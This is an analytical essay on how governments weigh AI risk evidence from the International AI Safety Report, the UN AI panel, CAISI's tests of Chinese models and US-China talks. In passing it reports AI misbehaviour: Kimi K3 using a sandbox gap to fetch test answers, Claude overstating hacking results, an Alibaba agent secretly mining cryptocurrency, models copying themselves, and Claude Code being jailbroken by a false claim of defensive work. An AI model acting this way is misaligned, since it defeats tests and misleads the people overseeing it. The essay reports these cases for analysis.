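Experts disagree about how much AI helps an amateur make a biological weapon. As evidence of AI models' technical knowledge, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses.

An amateur with good advice may still be unable to do the work, so some researchers run uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. The volunteers usually do harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. One recent study found that models without safeguards helped substantially. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they had few participants and tested weaker models.

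The International AI Safety Report concludes that there is "substantial uncertainty" about the overall risk. Some experts think AI makes these weapons somewhat easier to develop, while others stress how hard it still is to get equipment and regulated materials. The discussion gives no probability and doesn't say how many experts hold each view, so a minister can learn from it why experts disagree but not how evenly they are split.

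### How much of the evidence comes from companies

The report cites Anthropic's own document on its Claude 4 models for the study that found substantial help. Its chart comparing AI models with experts on weapons-related tests also relies on figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has helped pay for another uplift study, which had not reported results when the report was completed.

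An asterisk beside a reference appears to mark a company source. In the discussion of biological and chemical weapons, before the part on mitigation, 15 of the 58 works cited, about a quarter, have one. That share understates the companies' role, because they supplied much of the direct evidence on what the leading models can do. The asterisk also seems to leave out some company research, such as the paper on Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3.

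The report usually names companies as the source in its detailed chapters, but not always in its summary. The chapter on cyberattacks says AI developers increasingly report that attackers use their models, and all five references for this have an asterisk. The executive summary says only that criminal groups and state-linked attackers "are actively using" AI in their operations. An official who reads only the summary can't tell that companies supplied much of the evidence, just as Australia's minister couldn't tell that a reassurance about the Medicare breach came from OpenAI.

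The report also lacks secret evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that data on biological and chemical risks is often classified, especially when it concerns how states use AI. An intelligence agency might therefore disagree with the report for good reasons that it couldn't publish.

### Endorsing the report and using it

Most of the thirty countries often described as backing the report only nominated an adviser. According to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Ministers from Britain and India went further and wrote forewords. India's Ashwini Vaishnaw agreed that methods for managing AI risk are still immature. Britain's Kanishka Narayan called the report an essential tool but didn't discuss its findings.

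The United States backed the 2025 edition but declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed. The administration may have objected to international assessments in general rather than to the evidence, because nine days after publication the US delegate told the UN General Assembly that its new AI panel was an overreach. Researchers at American universities still helped to write the report, and American companies reviewed it.

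It is harder to show that a government has used the report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) is a web page, since updated, that summarises the report and names Australia's adviser. Such publicity doesn't show that the findings changed a decision. It is unclear whether any law or national strategy has relied on the report. A citation alone wouldn't prove reliance, since US agencies often cite comments that they then reject. The UN panel has clearly used the report, which it cites when warning that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

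### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 by adopting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The resolution calls for an annual summary of existing research that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and for briefs on particular subjects when the panel thinks they are needed. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* adds that the panel will update governments and hear their views up to twice a year.

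Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there were more than 2,600 candidates. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and he then proposed 40. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the Assembly approved his list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

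The American delegate, who had asked for the vote, said the panel went well beyond the UN's mandate and competence. She also said the United States wouldn't cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and called the panel's selection "nontransparent", as the Inquirer reported. The panel had no findings to dispute yet and has no power to regulate. It includes two experts from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

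Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member because of his links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

The members serve in their personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government, but some have commercial ties. One member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. At a UN event in September, she said that "investing in fear" wasn't helpful. An official might discount her remark because her employer sells AI, but Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, made a similar point at the same event.

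### What the panel has published

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share. On biological weapons, the panel is firmer than the Safety Report about the direction of the risk, finding that AI is progressively lowering the expertise a non-state group needs. Like the Safety Report, it considers the size of the effect poorly understood.

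Despite its warning about companies, the panel relies on them for some of its claims. It says that openly available models are reaching capabilities that could threaten national infrastructure, and cites Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and an article by Mozilla, which had used Mythos to find flaws in Firefox. UK AISI had published its own tests of Mythos by then, but the panel doesn't cite them for this claim. A government might treat the UN report as independent confirmation of Anthropic's warning when the report is partly repeating that warning.

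Tucker, Dignum and colleagues make a broader version of this criticism in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They argue that the panel relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them without explaining how it corrects for bias. One of their examples, an estimate of how fast AI agents are improving, is weaker because the panel's references include work on that question by METR. METR isn't a developer, though it depends on companies for access to some models.

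The panel lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its donors. Tucker and colleagues object that it doesn't disclose the amounts or conditions of the donations, or its members' interests. They stress that these omissions aren't evidence of capture. Dignum, one of the critics, served on the UN body that recommended creating such a panel, so the criticism doesn't come only from opponents of the idea.

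The second publication of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was a brief on OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. The brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, is dated 21 September 2026, less than four weeks after OpenAI's technical report. The panel found that stopping these agents did not guarantee that humans could control more capable ones.

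This sounds much more alarming than the Safety Report, which judged in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. But the two documents define loss of control differently. In the Safety Report, it means that nobody has control of the system or a clear way to regain it, while in the UN brief it means that humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop the system. OpenAI's agents could fit the brief's definition even though the company stopped them, so an official who compares only the headlines might overestimate how far expert opinion has moved.

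dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports from the brief that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Those figures match METR's review, which used transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The panel adds expert judgement and a comparison with other research, but it doesn't seem to have had its own access to the evidence.

Guterres strongly supported the brief. On the same day, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control and called for an independent supervisory body. Given the timing, the brief probably did not persuade them, though some may have seen its findings in advance.

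### Whether wide membership helps

Supporters of a broad panel argue that governments are more likely to trust findings that experts from their own region helped to write. This matters most for countries that can't test frontier models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says these include many rich countries. The argument is plausible, but the February vote doesn't show whether governments believed the July report, because they were voting on the panel's members before it had published anything.

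Critics expect broad membership to produce vague and late reports. Ressa told reporters that the panel had been deliberately cautious and had included a finding only when it had broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). No member had to agree with every point. Tucker and colleagues say the result plays down disagreement, although the panel describes documenting disagreement as part of its mandate.

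Requiring consensus makes the panel's warnings more convincing, but the absence of a warning becomes less reassuring. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible dangers are real. If a small group of experts warns about 80 of the real dangers and 90 of the 900 false ones, 47% of its warnings are right. If a large panel that needs consensus warns about only 40 of the real dangers and 9 of the false ones, 82% of its warnings are right. But a danger the panel doesn't mention has a 6% chance of being real, compared with 2% for a danger the small group doesn't mention.

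These figures are invented and based on the assumption that members disagree only about the evidence. If some members block findings that embarrass their own country, governments can learn even less from the panel's silence. Publishing minority views would help in both cases, because governments could then see which dangers the panel had considered and why members disagreed.

### The climate comparison

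The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often compare the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The UN panel, the IPCC and the International AI Safety Report give governments very different roles.

| | Safety Report | UN AI panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | About 30 writers | 40 members | More than 700 selected authors in the last cycle |
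| Governments' main role | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members | Approve the summary for policymakers line by line |
| Time between main reports | About a year | A year | About eight years for the last cycle |

Tucker and colleagues consider line-by-line approval the IPCC's most serious independence problem, because it lets governments influence how a summary presents the science. A government can use it to weaken a sentence it dislikes. But once its delegates have approved the sentence, the government can't easily dismiss it as someone else's opinion. It is hard to measure whether the approval process makes states trust the science or one another, because governments that value the science may also take the process most seriously.

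The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which a separate advisory council could add dissenting footnotes and change the report's wording, but each change would need a two-thirds majority. This would stop one country from blocking a sentence, though a large bloc could still rewrite it.

The UN panel says it had full discretion over its July report. Governments therefore had less chance to weaken the text than they would at the IPCC, but they also have less reason to feel bound by it. The United States, for example, can reject the report without contradicting anything its delegates approved.

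So far, broad membership hasn't made the UN panel slow. It produced its first report about three months after it first met, though it left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards. By comparison, the IPCC's last cycle ran from 2015 to 2023, and the next will end in 2029 or 2030 (Geden, 2025). The Safety Report's team publishes updates between editions, such as *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), which covers safeguards and risk management.

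Even an annual report may be too slow for AI. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. The February 2026 Safety Report drew on evidence published before December 2025, so it came too early to cover Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April.

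The other big difference from climate science is who holds the evidence. Governments and universities collect much of the world's climate data, and scientists in many countries can analyse it. Private firms, by contrast, produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the UN panel. The panel's mandate is to summarise existing research, and doesn't give it the right to inspect a model or demand a company's records. The mandate also excludes military AI, so the panel can't settle a dispute about a rival country's secret weapons programme.

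Guterres has encouraged experts from leading AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel. That could give the panel better information about the newest models, but the companies would still decide what to share.

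## AI risk claims between the United States and China

When the United States voted against the UN panel, its delegate warned that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies. China has its own reasons to doubt American claims about AI, because the United States restricts Chinese access to advanced chips and many of the warnings come from companies that compete with Chinese ones. The Chinese government is more likely to believe a warning it can check, or one about an accident that could just as easily happen in China.

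### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built privately with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results. The last column is a rough judgement of how well a sceptic could check them.

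| Measure | Result | Can a sceptic check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks | On the public benchmarks |
| Cost at similar performance | One US model cost 35% less on average | Yes, though prices change |
| Agent hijacking | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to follow planted malicious instructions | The DeepSeek half |
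| Jailbreaking | The same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models | The DeepSeek half |
| Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading ones | Only with CAISI's list of narratives |

DeepSeek releases its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. A Chinese laboratory could repeat the jailbreaks without permission and check whether DeepSeek's model complies with 94% of malicious requests. The 8% figure for the American models is harder to check, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their closed models in China, and only one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, has open weights. The Chinese government therefore has to take that figure largely on trust.

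Some of the measures are also weaker than they seem. NIST's summary gives only a ratio for hijacking, and a model that is 12 times as likely to be hijacked could fail 60% of the time compared with 5% for another model, or 1.2% compared with 0.1%. Jailbreaking rates matter less for an open model, because a determined attacker can retrain it to drop its safeguards. A Chinese official would be unlikely to accept an American agency's list of misleading Chinese narratives.

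The way Washington presented the results gave Beijing a simpler reason to dismiss them. In its AI plan, the administration had told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) led with the phrase "adversary AI". Lutnick's department promotes American AI, so he would probably have said much the same if the gap had been half as large, though none of this makes the 94% figure wrong.

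CAISI's later reports were more favorable to Chinese developers. NIST called Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. American officials who want tighter chip controls would welcome evidence that Chinese developers are catching up, so such a finding from an American agency is not clearly a claim against interest.

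### The Kimi K3 assessment

Officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing, but on 23 July it and UK AISI released an assessment of Kimi K3, then Moonshot's latest model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was well behind the best American ones at hacking. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on the simulated company network that UK AISI had also used to test Mythos, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking.

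Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The other main test, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying, but it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average.

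CAISI also places models on a common scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, raising a 50% chance to about 91%. Kimi K3's score comes from ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the testers could run. But Carnegie Mellon University has made ExploitBench public, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat that test with the model's open weights.

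British involvement should have made the assessment somewhat more credible abroad, because Britain has less to gain from a poor result for a Chinese company. But the two institutes worked together and their governments are close allies, so Beijing wouldn't treat their judgments as independent of each other. It might also notice that Washington was still willing to publish a report on a Chinese model while keeping its assessments of American models private.

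### Accusations from American companies

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. It said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers got the model to cooperate by claiming to work for a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. It also said that Claude often overstated its results, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

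Anthropic described the stages of the attack but published no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that other defenders could look for in their own logs. Security researchers criticized the omission, and several doubted that the attack had been as close to fully automatic as the company said. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Chinese firms release many of the best open models, which gave Beijing a reason to agree with him.

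Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude for spying and that they were linked to the Chinese state. It could see how they used Claude because it had the conversations. Linking them to the Chinese state required more evidence, and Anthropic didn't publish its grounds for the link. China denied involvement, and a US House committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Admitting that spies had misused its product was partly against Anthropic's interest, but the company had barred Chinese-owned firms from its services two months earlier, so Beijing was unlikely to see it as neutral.

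The other accusation is about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* recounts that Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team of doing this to Claude on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that the first three had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can't check such figures without Anthropic's records. They can question the Chinese models, but a model that calls itself Claude may have learned to do so from chatbot text on the web rather than through distillation.

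The US government sided with the companies. Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3 and of training it on Nvidia chips that the US bars from export to China. Business Standard describes no evidence for either charge and says Moonshot had not responded.

Moonshot's silence is hard to interpret because it could hardly disprove the copying claim without opening its training data to competitors, which even an innocent company might refuse to do. If Moonshot could easily prove its innocence, it would have good reason to do so, especially as it is reportedly heading for a $50 billion valuation.

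OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the US government to consider restricting releases of open models linked to unauthorised distillation. Such restrictions would remove some of the two companies' cheapest competitors. The distillation accusation could still be true, but a Chinese official who thinks American companies cite AI risk to win protection from competition would see the request as support for that view.

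### A Chinese model that cheated on a test

In August 2026 the American research firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had got out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. Asharq Al-Awsat carried the news around the world under the headline *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026), but the event was less dramatic than the headline. According to Business Standard, the sandbox blocked incoming connections but not outgoing ones. Kimi K3 found this while inspecting its surroundings and, without breaking into anything, looked up the answers to its hacking test on the code-sharing site GitHub and used them.

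Although the evidence came from a Chinese model, an American firm made the claim. Its account was restrained, however. Its chief executive, Yaron Singer, called the behaviour "specification gaming", meaning that the model met the terms of the test without doing what the testers wanted, and the firm acknowledged the gap in the sandbox. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already made similar escapes, so the report didn't make Chinese AI look uniquely dangerous. Most importantly, a Chinese laboratory could check the claim by downloading Kimi K3 and leaving the same gap in a sandbox.

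Chinese researchers have also reported risks. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai said that an open model from Meta had made working copies of itself in 50% of trials, and one from Alibaba in 90%. The researchers had told the models to do this and given them the tools, so the study shows that the models could copy themselves but not that they would try to unprompted. A year later, a team from Alibaba reported that an agent in training had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to. Alibaba had little to gain from reporting this, and the Chinese government couldn't dismiss it as an American attempt to hold China back.

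### Scientists talking to scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award. They first met in Britain in October 2023 and have since met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, they called on governments and developers to keep advanced AI under human control.

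A statement that both sides sign is harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda. Some of the Chinese members are also well regarded by their government. President Xi Jinping wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work, though the letter does not show that Xi took his advice on AI risk.

Official language that resembles the scientists' statements does not necessarily show their influence. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi's remark sounds much like the Shanghai statement, but China's Global AI Governance Initiative had used almost the same words in October 2023, before the scientists published their first joint statement. The scientists may have borrowed the phrase from the government, or both may have taken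 it from a wider debate.

Chinese policy documents rarely list their sources, so nobody can count them the way Tran and colleagues counted American commenters' sources. State-linked media occasionally describe their own. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on conversations with a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and a leading participant in unspecified unofficial US-China talks. It also quotes someone close to China's negotiators, so the account evidently has some access to them, but the commentary can't show whom the negotiators believe.

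### Two accounts of one dialogue

The Biden administration held official talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024. A new series of talks began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the new talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive". At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

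ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical apart from the dialogue's name. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China called it the AI Dialogue. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and continued to use "AI".

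The two sides' accounts of what was said about military AI differ more seriously. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Xinhua's account attributes the remark about human control to Xi alone and doesn't mention weapons. An ally that wanted to know what the two leaders had agreed would have to rely on Bessent's statement alone.

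United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round. Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). If they do, Chinese officials could question American methods directly instead of reading Lutnick's summary of the results. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri made a related proposal that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the two sides met as planned and what came of it.

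### Containment or shared accidents

One view is that Beijing sees American warnings about AI as a way to hold China back. The policies that accompany the warnings support this view. CAISI's report on DeepSeek came with advice not to rely on foreign AI, and the complaints about distillation came with a request for limits on open models. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. But China would object to such rules whether or not it believed the warnings, so its protests are weak evidence of what it believes.

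The other view is that warnings about accidents are easier to believe because both countries face the same ones. China's apparent priorities for the dialogue fit this view. Yuyuan Tantian lists three: agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, settling how to report incidents in which a model escapes, and giving China and other countries a full part in discussions of AI. By then, the best-known accidents of this kind were those American companies had reported about their own models. If Beijing had thought those reports were invented to contain China, it would have had little reason to want a reporting system for such accidents.

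However, a government gives up little by joining a dialogue. China may have agreed to it to help the trade talks, and its third priority would raise its standing whatever the risks turn out to be. On the American side, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks. There is good evidence that China wants to hear about accidents, but much weaker evidence that it accepts any particular American claim about how dangerous AI is.

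The incident channel will be most useful if each side can believe the other during a crisis. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, also quoted by The Straits Times, asked how either government could convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents wasn't a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered such an attack would also call it an accident.

Suppose an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If the country responsible would claim it was an accident after every real accident and after 90% of attacks, the claim raises the chance of an accident only from 50% to 53%. A warning sent before the other side notices the intrusion is much stronger evidence. If the country would send one in 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, because a warning would spoil an attack, receiving one raises the chance of an accident from 50% to 92%.

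Records of what the agents did would also help, but they might reveal how the model works, which is a version of the disclosure dilemma. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). He added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. If its agent had got into a Chinese government system instead, the Chinese government might have noticed before the US government knew about it.
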